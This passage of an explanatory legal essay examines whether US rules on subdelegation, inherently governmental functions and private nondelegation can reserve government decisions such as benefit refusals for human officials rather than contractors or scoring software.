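# Legal limits on delegating public power, and whether they can reserve decisions for humans

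## Delegation, discretion and the question of who decides

In public law, delegation means that a person or body holding a legal power authorizes another to exercise it. Governments cannot work without delegation. A statute may say that the head of an agency determines who is disabled, but one person cannot read all the files. The US Social Security Administration received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, according to *United States*, a survey of American law on automated administration (Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, 2026). Agency heads therefore pass the work to staff, companies and, increasingly, software.

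Several legal systems limit the delegation of public power. The people who framed those limits mostly had clerks, contractors and private boards in mind. Whether the same limits also reserve some decisions for humans is a newer question, and the answer depends on a few older terms.

### The basic terms

Subdelegation happens when an agency or official passes on a power that a statute gave them. Some grants of power prohibit it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, allowed each agency's chief AI officer to waive certain safeguards for a particular AI system, but added that this responsibility "shall not be delegated down to other officials". If a statute contained those words and a deputy signed the waiver, the waiver would be ultra vires, meaning done without legal authority, and a court could set it aside.

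Discretion is the freedom to choose between lawful courses of action. An official has none when checking whether an applicant has turned 67, but has a good deal when deciding whether somebody is "unable to work", a question on which two conscientious officials may differ. The choice of decision-maker therefore matters more when the decision involves discretion.

Courts enforce these limits through judicial review. A judge examines whether officials stayed within their powers and followed a proper process, usually without asking what the judge would have done. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside federal action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". However, Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, calls much of this review shallow. The paper points out that American courts mostly do not review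 an agency's choice of whom to pursue, and that one claimant's successful appeal does little to repair a faulty system.

Procedural due process is a separate US constitutional right to a fair chance to respond before or after the government takes a person's liberty or property. As Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman explain, it requires notice, a hearing and a neutral arbiter, and courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's interest. Scholars still dispute whether the arbiter has to be human. Because due process concerns the fairness of the procedure and ultra vires concerns whether the right official decided, a claimant can win on either ground alone.

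An automated decision is an official outcome that software produces without human judgment on the individual case. Rubber-stamping is formally approving a recommendation without examining it. Most of the legal difficulty arises because a rubber-stamped decision is issued in a person's name but may involve no more human thought than an automated one.

### Officials, contractors and machines

The law treats a transfer of work differently depending on who or what receives it. Passing a power to a junior official keeps it inside the government. Hamburger (2023), a law professor at Columbia, argues that a branch of government may pass some powers down within itself even where the US Constitution forbids it to hand them to outsiders. Officials also answer to their superiors but can refuse their orders. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by legal scholars writing in Lawfare, notes that human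 subordinates may resist an unlawful order, fear prosecution under a later president or leak to the press, and that AI systems by default would do none of this.

A contractor or private body is outside that chain of command. It answers to the agency through a contract and to its owners for its profits. But it is a legal person, so it can hold rights and duties, and others can sue it.

A machine is not a legal person and cannot hold a power, so "delegation to a machine" is strictly a figure of speech. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats AI systems as part of the structure of a bureaucracy, with no moral status of their own, and places all answerability on the humans in it. When a program determines the outcome, a court may still hold that the official decided with the help of a tool, that the vendor decided through its product, or that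 nobody exercised the power.

Writers on AI have turned to the older doctrines partly because they have little else to draw on. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman found no national legislation that sets out a legal basis for AI in public administration, and Engstrom expects courts to settle most disputes over it under existing law. The situations are also similar, because an agency that installs a model, like one that hires a company, hands work to something it may not fully understand or control. In *Can the robot procure for you?*, Sanchez-Graells discusses a 2021 book by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who used the limits on government outsourcing as an analogy for decisions that need human involvement. Rookard, in *Inherently Human Functions*, borrows from the US category of inherently governmental functions (work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it).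 Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the law that controls expert agencies.

### Rules, scores and text

The kind of software also matters. The oldest kind applies fixed rules that people wrote, such as "refuse if income exceeds this sum". It gives the same answer on the same facts, and anyone with the code can trace how it reached that answer. Whoever wrote the rule has already exercised any discretion there was.

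Statistical models learn from past cases which features tend to go with which outcomes, then give each new case a score or category. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman describe one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that analyzes the annual filings of investment advisers and marks each as high, medium or low priority for investigation. People chose the data and the categories, but nobody wrote the rule behind a particular mark.

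Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce text such as a summary of a medical file or a draft refusal with reasons. This creates a separate problem for courts, because judges rely on written reasons as evidence that an official thought about the case, and a language model can write them in seconds. Language models are one kind of generative AI, which also includes systems that make images and sound. Reported uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

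"AI" is often used for all of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a federal body that studies agency procedure, Karanicolas (2024) accepts this loose usage, arguing that what matters is the displacement of human judgment, whatever the technique. Engstrom gives a practical reason to agree: a definition limited to sophisticated machine learning would miss low-tech tools that have done real damage, such as the "crude" Michigan program that wrongly flagged thousands of people for unemployment fraud.

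The official count of federal AI uses for 2025, published in April 2026, is 3,611. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the rise at 105%, from a first 2024 count of 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, from a later 2024 count of 2,133. Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but the agency said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that its reporting had changed more than its practice. The total is also incomplete because it omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in consolidated form. Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known status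 were still in pilot or earlier, and that 445 uses, about 12%, were labeled "high-impact", which triggers extra safeguards. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about those safeguards. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses whose origin agencies disclosed.

### One benefit claim

Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged spine claims a disability benefit. The statute says that the commissioner of the benefits agency determines whether a claimant is unable to work, and the commissioner has lawfully subdelegated that power to district officers. A company under contract collects the medical records and enters the facts into a scoring program it built. The claim scores 41 out of 100, below the pass mark of 60 that the company set, so a company employee drafts a refusal and sends it, with 69 others, to a district officer.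 The officer signs all 70 in four hours, spending about three and a half minutes on each. The legal question is who decided the worker's claim.

If a court goes by the signature, the officer made the decision, because the officer held the power and the letter bears the officer's name. The court treats everything before the signature as preparation. This approach is easy to apply, and the claimant knows whose decision to challenge. But it also permits any amount of outside control over the decision, as long as an authorised person signs at the end.

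A court that looks for the reasoning will trace it to the score, and the score to the company. The pass mark matters more, because it determines how ill every claimant in the country must be to receive money, and the officer may not know it exists.

The US government now uses a version of this approach in recruitment. In the memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), head of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, advised agencies on when an AI output becomes "a principal basis" for a decision, the condition for the high-impact label. Kupor describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal". To supply the justification, an official must review the underlying record and reach an independent conclusion. Ratifying the output without that review is not enough, whatever the paperwork shows, and neither is recording reasons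 that merely restate the machine's. On that test, the worker's score was a principal basis for the refusal. The agency would only have to test and monitor the software, or obtain a waiver. The memorandum does not make a decision void, and it gives applicants no enforceable rights.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that under Kupor's test a tool can heavily influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. In the 2025 inventory, agencies had already listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be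 easier, but it would also cover a program that only sorts mail. Kupor's test is better targeted but harder to enforce, because it depends on a written record to show what an official was thinking.

On another view, the decision formally stayed with the officer, who could have sent the draft back. American case law gives this view some support. As Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman summarise *Sierra Club v. Costle*, a 1981 federal appeals ruling, an agency may rely on computer-assisted decision-making if it opens the method to public comment, identifies the uncertainties and keeps responsibility for the decision. But officials can keep the power to overrule while it becomes harder to use. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy group critical of deregulation, describes the use of an AI tool called SweetREX to review federal housing regulations and draft the repeal of consumer finance rules.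 Staff had to justify each disagreement with its recommendations in writing, but did not have to explain agreement.

Small changes to the worker's case move the answers apart.

| What happens | Who signs | Whose reasoning | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer reads the medical file and writes fresh reasons | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| The officer signs without opening the file | Officer | Company and software | Officer, on paper |
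| The officer needs a manager's consent to depart from the score | Officer | Company and software | Manager |
| The software sends the refusal itself | Nobody | Company and software | Nobody, until the claimant appeals |

The real Social Security Administration was more careful than the invented agency. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman describe a model that identified claims likely to succeed so that staff could grant them sooner. A human examiner still had to approve each one. At first the examiner had to do so jointly with a medical expert, but after a rule change in 2010 examiners could approve some claims alone. On appeal, the agency used predicted chances of success to move stronger cases up the queue, but hid the predictions from the people deciding the cases.

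### Three questions for every case

The cases on delegation differ in their facts and their legal systems, but the same three questions apply to each.

1. Who may hold the power? Some rules depend on the recipient's status alone, so that a company with a flawless record is still a company and still disqualified. Others accept an outsider who works under an official's supervision.
2. What counts as deciding? The signature, the reasoning and the power to overrule are the main candidates. Much depends on how the court describes the work, because "gathering information" and "applying a pass mark" may be the same keystroke.
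3. How much review keeps the decision in official hands? The bare right to say no is the least a rule could ask for, and a fresh look at every file is close to the most.

Karanicolas warns that putting a human "in the loop" is unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. More human review does not guarantee better decisions either. Coglianese and Lai argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that officials also make errors, individually and in groups, and that automation may reduce them. The rules on delegation rarely settle whether officials or automated systems make better decisions. Most of them concern who has authority to decide, so even an accurate decision can be unlawful if the wrong body makes it.

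## US federal rules on inherently governmental functions

US federal agencies may hire companies for most kinds of work, but not to perform inherently governmental functions. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, contains this ban. The ban depends on who does the work, so it applies even when a company would be cheaper or more accurate than the agency's own staff. The difficulty has always been deciding which functions count as inherently governmental.

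### Where the rule came from

The category of inherently governmental functions began as an exception to a policy that favored contracting out. Circular A-76, which the White House budget office first issued in 1966, directed agencies to buy commercial services from private companies where they could. Under later versions, federal staff and outside bidders competed for the same work. The policy needed an exception because an agency cannot sensibly put its power to prosecute out to bid the way it can its cafeteria.

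The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which write the FAR together, proposed a subpart on that boundary in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation, Inherently Governmental Functions* (1994) and published it as subpart 7.5 in January 1996. The subpart made the boundary an instruction to contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for the government, and gave them a list of examples.

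Congress defined inherently governmental functions in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act) as those so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The definition covers using discretion to apply federal authority and making value judgments in government decisions, including judgments about who is entitled to money. It also covers work that binds the United States to a course of action, significantly affects the life, liberty or property of private persons, or controls federal employees or funds. It normally excludes gathering information, giving advice, and routine internal services such as mail and building security.

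The Act's practical purpose was to make agencies keep inventories of the work that companies might do. Its central phrase, "inherently governmental", was little help because it comes close to defining government work as work that the government must do. OMB tried to clarify the phrase in an attachment to Circular A-76, but according to an article in the National Law Review, the attachment was too vague for agencies to apply systematically.

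By 2009 Congress had directed OMB to write a single definition of inherently governmental functions for all agencies, and in a memorandum that March the president complained that the line between governmental and commercial work had become blurred. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of OMB that sets contracting policy, responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The letter kept the FAIR Act definition and added two tests for work not on any list, as well as a new category of critical functions. At first it addressed only civilian agencies, but in February 2012 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2012) extended it to all executive departments.

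The draft drew more than 30,350 comments. About 30,000 were copies of a form letter in favor of reserving much more work for government employees. About 240 were copies of another letter with the opposite concern, that managers would become afraid to use the private sector at all. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy declined to widen the definition, saying that agencies would lose access to expertise they needed.

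Rookard finds from the historical record that Congress and the executive developed the category because they feared that outsourcing would weaken the federal government's independence, accountability and capacity. Some scholars have suggested instead that it grew out of the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on giving unsupervised governmental power to private bodies. The Policy Letter fits Rookard's account well. It disclaims any constitutional interpretation, and much of it concerns whether an agency keeps enough trained people to understand what its contractors are doing.

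Because of this difference in origin, a court ruling that a function is inherently governmental under a constitutional test would not necessarily stop the executive from contracting it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014). Congress can also make exceptions to the procurement rule by ordinary statute, as it has for debt collection. The FAR's list of reserved work includes collecting public money "unless authorized by statute", and a statute lets agencies use private collectors.

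### Two tests for work on no list

An agency that wants to hire a contractor starts with the lists. If a statute or the Policy Letter's own list of 24 examples names the function, the agency must keep it in-house and need not go further. The FAR has a shorter list of 20. Its entries range from obvious attributes of a state to office work:

- directly conducting criminal investigations
- controlling prosecutions, and deciding cases other than by arbitration or similar methods
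- commanding military forces
- determining foreign policy
- deciding the content and application of regulations
- selecting people for federal jobs, including interviewing them
- approving federal licensing actions and inspections
- holding hearings on a person's eligibility to take part in government programs
- drafting testimony to Congress and replies to its letters

For anything else, the agency applies two tests, and the function is inherently governmental if it meets either.

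Under the nature-of-the-function test, the agency asks whether the work exercises the sovereign powers of the United States. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy gives three examples: representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting a person, and sentencing a convicted person to prison. Such work is inherently governmental regardless of how much discretion it involves, so an arrest qualifies even if a warrant leaves the officer no choice. Commenters doubted that the test would help much because governments exercise sovereign authority in so many ways, and the office conceded that the test's value "may be limited".

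The discretion test does more of the work. It has four steps.

1. Does the function call for discretion? If it does not, the test does not catch it.
2. Would the contractor's choice commit the government to one course of action where at least two were open? A contractor who chooses which laboratory method to use makes plenty of choices, but none of them commits the government to a policy.
3. Have existing policies, procedures or instructions already set a range of acceptable decisions? If nobody has set one, the function is inherently governmental.
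4. Do those same policies subject the contractor's choices to meaningful oversight and, whenever necessary, to an official's final approval? If they do not, the function is inherently governmental even though a range exists.

For example, when the government sells surplus property, officials must decide what to sell and on what terms. However, an agency may let a contractor sell the items at prices within a range the agency has set, because an official has already made the significant choice.

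A contractor may also develop options and recommend one, as long as an official can override the recommendation. But under the Policy Letter, a contractor must not do the work if its involvement would be so extensive, or its product so close to the final one, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's decision. Agencies have to consider whether shortage of time or other conditions will make final approval a mere formality. The letter's example is armed security in a volatile place. If the responsible official cannot foresee what the guards will face, nobody can define the range of acceptable conduct in advance, and the government may have to use its own personnel.

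An agency cannot always keep control of a contracted function by adding supervision, because federal law generally restricts "personal services" contracts, under which an agency manages a company's workers as if they were its own employees. Under the Policy Letter, an agency should not contract out a function if it could keep control only by supervising that closely.

If the disability agency described earlier were federal, its arrangement with the company would fail the discretion test at the third and fourth steps. The company chose the pass mark of 60, which committed the government to refusing everyone below it, and no agency policy had set a range for the mark. The officer who signed 70 refusals in four hours had final approval but could hardly have exercised it. If the agency had set the mark itself after studying the alternatives, and its officers had examined the medical files, the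 company's scoring would look much more like permitted support.

Some commenters proposed a "principal-agent" test instead, which would have reserved any function that was seriously risky to give to outsiders because the government would struggle to control them. The office agreed that risk underlies the whole category but rejected the test because it expected the test to identify much the same functions and cause more confusion.

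### Closely associated and critical functions

Outside the reserved category, the Policy Letter marks off two kinds of work that contractors may do under conditions. Closely associated functions are tasks that feed directly into a reserved decision, such as drafting a regulation or analyzing options for a policy. Contractor work on them can gradually shape the decision itself. Before hiring anyone, agencies must give "special consideration" to using federal employees, and an agency that still chooses a contractor has further duties. It must:

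- set ranges of acceptable decisions in the contract and arrange oversight in advance
- assign enough qualified employees to watch the work
- avoid turning the arrangement into unauthorized personal services
- make sure outsiders can tell contractors and their documents from officials and official documents
- deal with conflicts of interest

The list of closely associated functions includes inspection services, the detention and transport of prisoners, and legal advice to officials on what a statute means.

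A separate concern is critical functions, which an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of its operations, whether or not they feed into any official decision. One of the letter's examples is mediation at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which exists to mediate labor disputes. A contractor may do such work if the agency keeps enough skilled employees to manage the contractor and to continue the work if the contractor defaults. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy refused to publish a list of critical functions because a function that is central to one agency may be marginal to another. The test also depends on the agency's current capacity, so a wave of resignations could leave it over-reliant on a contractor whose duties have not changed.

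### Awarding a contract, step by step

The Policy Letter's most detailed illustration is the award of a contract. Suppose an agency wants a company to run a call center and has hired a support contractor to help with the purchase. The letter breaks the purchase into tasks and divides them between the agency and the support contractor.

| Stage | The support contractor may | A federal employee must |
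|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | Research the market and draft the statement of work | Determine what to buy and approve the statement of work |
| Estimating the cost | Supply figures for the estimate | Determine the government's independent estimate |
| Comparing the bids | Write a technical evaluation and advise the selection board | Vote on the selection board |
| Judging the price | Draft the price negotiation memorandum | Determine that the price is reasonable |
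| Making the award | Put the documents in the contract file | Award the contract |
| Managing the contract | Collect evidence and recommend a performance rating | Approve the rating, order changes or terminate the contract |

The tasks on the left are closely associated functions, so the extra duties apply to them, except for filing documents, which is ordinary clerical work.

The rules distinguish preparing a decision from making it, but in practice the line also depends on the employee's competence. A support contractor may write the whole memorandum explaining why a price is fair. But the Office of Federal Procurement Policy says the employee's approval cannot be a "rubber stamp" in which the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft or consider alternatives. So an agency with an experienced cost analyst may use a draft that an agency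 without one may not, even if the wording is identical.

The FAR and the Policy Letter differ on some steps. Both reserve votes on a source selection board, which chooses the winner. For an evaluation board, which assesses the bids beforehand, the letter treats only nonvoting membership as contractor work, whereas the FAR's list of generally permissible work also includes voting membership. The letter's list of reserved functions includes determining that a price is reasonable, which is missing from the FAR's list. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy promised to bring the FAR into line with the letter, but *Part 7—Acquisition Planning*, a comparison of the old and new FAR texts by the law firm Schwabe, shows that both versions omit price reasonableness. They also omit combat, which the letter had added to its list.

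### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, under which the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) should contain only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the regulation, began by posting model replacement text online. According to the National Law Review, agencies then had 30 days to adopt each part through a "class deviation", an agency-wide instruction to follow the new text instead of the codified text. The council released the new Part 7 on August 15, 2025, according to Schwabe. Part 7 contains the rules on inherently governmental functions.

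The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) keeps the ban on contractors performing inherently governmental functions. Manning (2026) writes in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, a memorandum to purchasing staff at the Office of Personnel Management, that subpart 7.5 was retained with plain-language edits and some reorganization. The memorandum also lists Policy Letter 11-01 among the remaining requirements. The new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the agency head responsible for ensuring that no purchase request or contract leads to a contractor performing a reserved function.

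When an office asks for a service, the agency head or a designated official must still certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The certifying official should focus on how much the arrangement would restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. The agency must resolve any disagreement about the certification before it invites bids.

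Some of the edits are less tidy than the description suggests. Schwabe's comparison shows that the old text gave three reasons why permitted work might come close to being inherently governmental: the nature of the function, the way the contractor performs it and the way the government manages the contract. The new text omits the first. It also groups a dozen formerly separate entries, including prisoner detention, under the heading of contract management support. That placement of detention looks like a drafting slip rather than a new policy, and it may never matter because the list is only illustrative.

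The council removed subpart 7.3, which governed the A-76 competitions between federal staff and companies, because, according to Manning, Congress has kept such competitions on hold since 2008. The hold also protects federal jobs. At the Defense Department, the restrictions bar managers from contracting out work that civilian employees perform, even when that work is entirely commercial.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted the new Part 7 on February 1, 2026, through its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*. The department's version is stricter than the civilian one. Officials must prepare the written determination using DoD Instruction 1100.22, the department's guide to dividing work among military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. They must also find that the Instruction does not exempt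 any of the work from performance by contractors.

10 U.S.C. 4508 adds conditions when the Defense Department hires contractors for purchasing work, such as evaluating bids, that is closely associated with inherently governmental functions. The contracting officer must first determine that the department's own personnel cannot reasonably be made available. Department personnel must still oversee the contractor and perform every inherently governmental function connected with the work, and the agency must address the contractor's conflicts of interest. Civilian agencies need only give special consideration to using their own employees. The department's conditions already appeared in the text that CustomsMobile reproduced in 2025.

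The Department of War also accepts that a crisis can make a contracted service inherently governmental. The contract for such a service must state that the contractor will stop performing it when a specified event occurs or when the contracting officer gives notice. The contractor must also plan for resuming the service afterwards.

Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026. One proposed rule would move the provisions on inherently governmental functions from Part 7 to Part 37, which covers service contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The FAR Council called this "a logical home for this service-specific requirement". Comments closed on July 23. The rule would also drop a contract clause on the right of first refusal of employment, which protected federal workers whose jobs went to a contractor, according to a notice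 in the Federal Register (2026).

According to OMB (2026), the proposed rules would also require a review of the regulation, with public input, at least every four years, so the FAR's lists of functions could be reconsidered regularly. The proposals gave no date for final rules. The overhaul was still under way in October, when Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that the government had asked Kevin Rhodes to stay on in a limited role to help complete it.

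### Enforcement

Agencies mostly enforce these rules themselves. The office that wants a service first decides whether the work is inherently governmental, even though it has a reason to want the contract. Contracting officers can question that decision, and at the Commerce Department, *Subpart 1307.5* requires them to send cases that raise substantial questions to procurement lawyers. The State Department has a similar rule in *Subpart 607.5—Inherently Governmental Functions* (2015). OMB may review and change an agency's classification of a function.

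If a contractor is found doing reserved work, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy expects the agency to correct the problem promptly. The agency may be able to regain control by supervising more closely. Otherwise it must hire staff to take over the work, and either end that part of the contract or let it lapse. The Policy Letter sets no penalty, and it does not undo decisions that the contractor has already shaped.

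Audits suggest that supervision is the weak point. In 2007 GAO examined 117 statements of work for professional and management support at the Department of Homeland Security. More than half called for services that closely supported inherently governmental functions, including policy development and help with purchasing. Program officials generally recognized this but had not assessed the risk that contractors' judgments would influence government decisions. Companies may lawfully do such work, but on the assumption that somebody is watching for the point at which support becomes decision-making, and GAO found little sign that anyone was.

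GAO also decides bid protests, in which companies challenge the way an agency is buying something. In 2006 it denied a protest by Brian X. Scott, who argued that solicitations for armed convoy protection in Iraq would have contractors do work that belonged to the military. Protests are an unlikely way to enforce this rule, because a company that wants a contract has little reason to argue that no company may have it.

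Federal employees have a better motive to challenge contracting out, because they can lose their jobs to it. In *AFGE v. United States* (2001), however, a federal appeals court held that employees and their union had no standing, or legal right to sue, over a decision to contract out the employees' work. The bid protest statute allowed only actual or prospective bidders with an economic interest to sue. The FAR later allowed one official, who represented the in-house side in an A-76 competition, to protest to GAO. According to Schwabe's comparison, the FAR rewrite deletes that passage along with the rest of subpart 7.3, although it had been of little use while the competitions were on hold.

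Under Section 6, the Policy Letter creates no right that a person can enforce against the government and no ground for challenging an agency's action. Someone refused a benefit by a contractor would need another argument, such as due process or a statute that gave the decision to a named official. The rule still shapes contracts before agencies sign them, and a careful contracting officer can stop one that would break it. But Rookard describes decades of guidance that often frustrated the agencies trying to follow it, and wants any similar rule for algorithms to let injured people sue.

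### Contracts, employees and software

Subpart 7.5 applies to contracts for services, but not to the appointment of employees, advisory committees or personal services contracts that a statute authorizes. Its lists and written determination concern work that a contractor might do in place of a federal employee. The subpart does not address how the employee does the work.

If a company runs a scoring program and sends a federal benefits agency the scores as a service, the agency must determine that the company is not performing a reserved function. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy also requires employees to give closer attention to contractor recommendations that may influence their decisions, so the benefits officer must examine the scores more carefully. Final action must reflect "the independent conclusions of agency officials and not those of contractors". If the agency's own staff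 built the program, there is no contractor and the agency doesn't have to make that determination, even though the claimant's score could be the same. A program that the agency buys as a finished product and runs itself falls between these two cases, since the purchase may involve no service.

The Policy Letter's general statement of policy is wider, calling for government action to result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". An official who accepts every score unread does not exercise such judgment, whoever wrote the program. But the letter implements this policy only through duties concerning contractors and the employees who manage them or rely on their work. An employee who defers completely to the agency's own software does not violate any rule in subpart 7.5.

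## US constitutional limits on giving public power to private bodies

The US Constitution sets limits that an ordinary statute cannot waive, and people regulated by a statute can ask a court to enforce them. By contrast, Congress can write exceptions to the procurement rules, which give nobody grounds to sue when a contractor does reserved work. The public nondelegation doctrine restricts what Congress may delegate to another branch of government. The private nondelegation doctrine applies when Congress, the President or an agency gives federal power to someone outside the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the government may accept help from private bodies but may not give them unsupervised authority.

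### The public doctrine and the "intelligible principle"

Article I of the Constitution gives the federal legislative power to Congress. Since Congress cannot settle every detail, it lets agencies fill in the rest. Courts accept this if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from the 1928 tariff case *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. Under this test, a court asks whether Congress made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

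Almost every statute passes this test. The Supreme Court has upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices, for example, and has not struck down a statute under the test since 1935. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that in June 2026 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a law on refrigerant gases, a case it could have used to modify or replace the test.

One of the 1935 cases, *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, also involved private bodies. Trade groups could draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries, which became law if the President approved them. The government argued that the industries' participation made up for the lack of guidance from Congress. The Court answered that turning private groups into legislatures would make things worse. Because the President had complete discretion over the proposals, he held the power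 in law and the groups were only advisers, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). The Court struck the scheme down because Congress had given the President too much power with too little guidance.

### The coal cases

The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 gave private companies a more direct role. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half its miners agreed on maximum hours, the agreement bound the other producers too. Similar agreements set minimum wages in each district, and no public body had to approve the terms of either kind of agreement.

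In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let large coal producers set labor costs for their smaller competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because officials are presumed to be disinterested, whereas the large producers were regulating their own competitors. It held that the arrangement violated the smaller producers' right to due process. The opinion does not separate the objection that the large producers were private from the objection that they had a stake in the outcome, and scholars still disagree about which was decisive.

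Congress rewrote the law in 1937. The producers were still private and self-interested, but their boards could now propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), reasoning that the boards functioned subordinately to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them and set the prices itself. Courts still use those words as the subordination test, to decide whether a private body works under an agency with that kind of control.

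Since then, appeals courts have let private bodies propose regulations and do routine work such as collecting fees. They have been less willing to let a private body share power equally with an agency. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases about agencies, struck down a law that had Amtrak, the passenger railroad, write performance standards jointly with a federal regulator. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside two years later because it considered Amtrak part of the government. The political branches had created Amtrak, controlled its board and defined its mission. Congress's description of Amtrak as a private company did not bind the Court.

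### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

The Supreme Court returned to the subordination test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It decided the case 6–3 on June 27, 2025, as TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go* reports. Federal law requires telecommunications carriers to help pay for affordable service across the country. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects the money in the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes low-income customers, rural hospitals, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, manages the fund.

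Every quarter the company projects the fund's spending and the carriers' revenue. The FCC uses these projections to set the "contribution factor", the share of certain revenue that each carrier must pay. If the company projected $2 billion of spending and $8 billion of revenue, the factor would be about 25%. An error in either projection would change what every carrier owes. Under FCC rules, the projections count as approved if the FCC takes no action within 14 days of publishing them.

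The challengers, led by an advocacy group called Consumers' Research, argued that a private company was in effect deciding how much to tax the industry. The Court disagreed. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a later appeals ruling, picks out four reasons:

- The FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget.
- The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".
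- The company had to carry out all its tasks in line with the FCC's directives.
- The FCC could review the company's actions de novo, meaning afresh and without deferring to the company's view.

Above all, the FCC could revise the projections before they had any effect. The challengers replied that in practice the FCC rubber-stamped them. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that it is enough that a private party's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

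The appeals court had doubts about both Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company, and it held that the combination was unconstitutional even if neither was on its own. Kagan rejected this theory, reasoning that combining two failed arguments does not produce a successful one.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented and would have struck the scheme down under the public nondelegation doctrine, because they considered the contributions a tax for which Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately, partly to say that delegations to independent agencies raise a distinct problem because the President does not control them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also joined the majority, but she doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as an independent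 rule and found no support for it in the Constitution's text.

### Approval without examination

*Consumers' Research* appears to allow a good deal of rubber-stamping. An agency that approves everything a private body sends it, without reading any of it, still decides in the constitutional sense as long as it could have refused. The Supreme Court's requirement concerns the official's legal power, and is much weaker than the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's requirement in Policy Letter 11-01, which concerns the official's time and competence.

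The ruling may not extend to every case, because other controls also limited the company in this one. Its work was largely calculation, and the FCC's rules require the company to ask for guidance when a rule is unclear. A private body that makes policy, or that its agency has never instructed, would be harder to defend on the same reasoning.

In the case of the worker with the damaged spine, each of the 70 refusals needed the district officer's signature, so an official approved each one, however hurriedly. But nobody in the agency approved the scoring company's pass mark, and choosing it was a policy decision rather than a calculation. A court applying *Consumers' Research* could accept the signature and still object to the pass mark. The agency could probably remove that objection by formally adopting the mark, even after a cursory look, but the worker could still bring a due process claim.

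### When an agency brings in an outsider on its own

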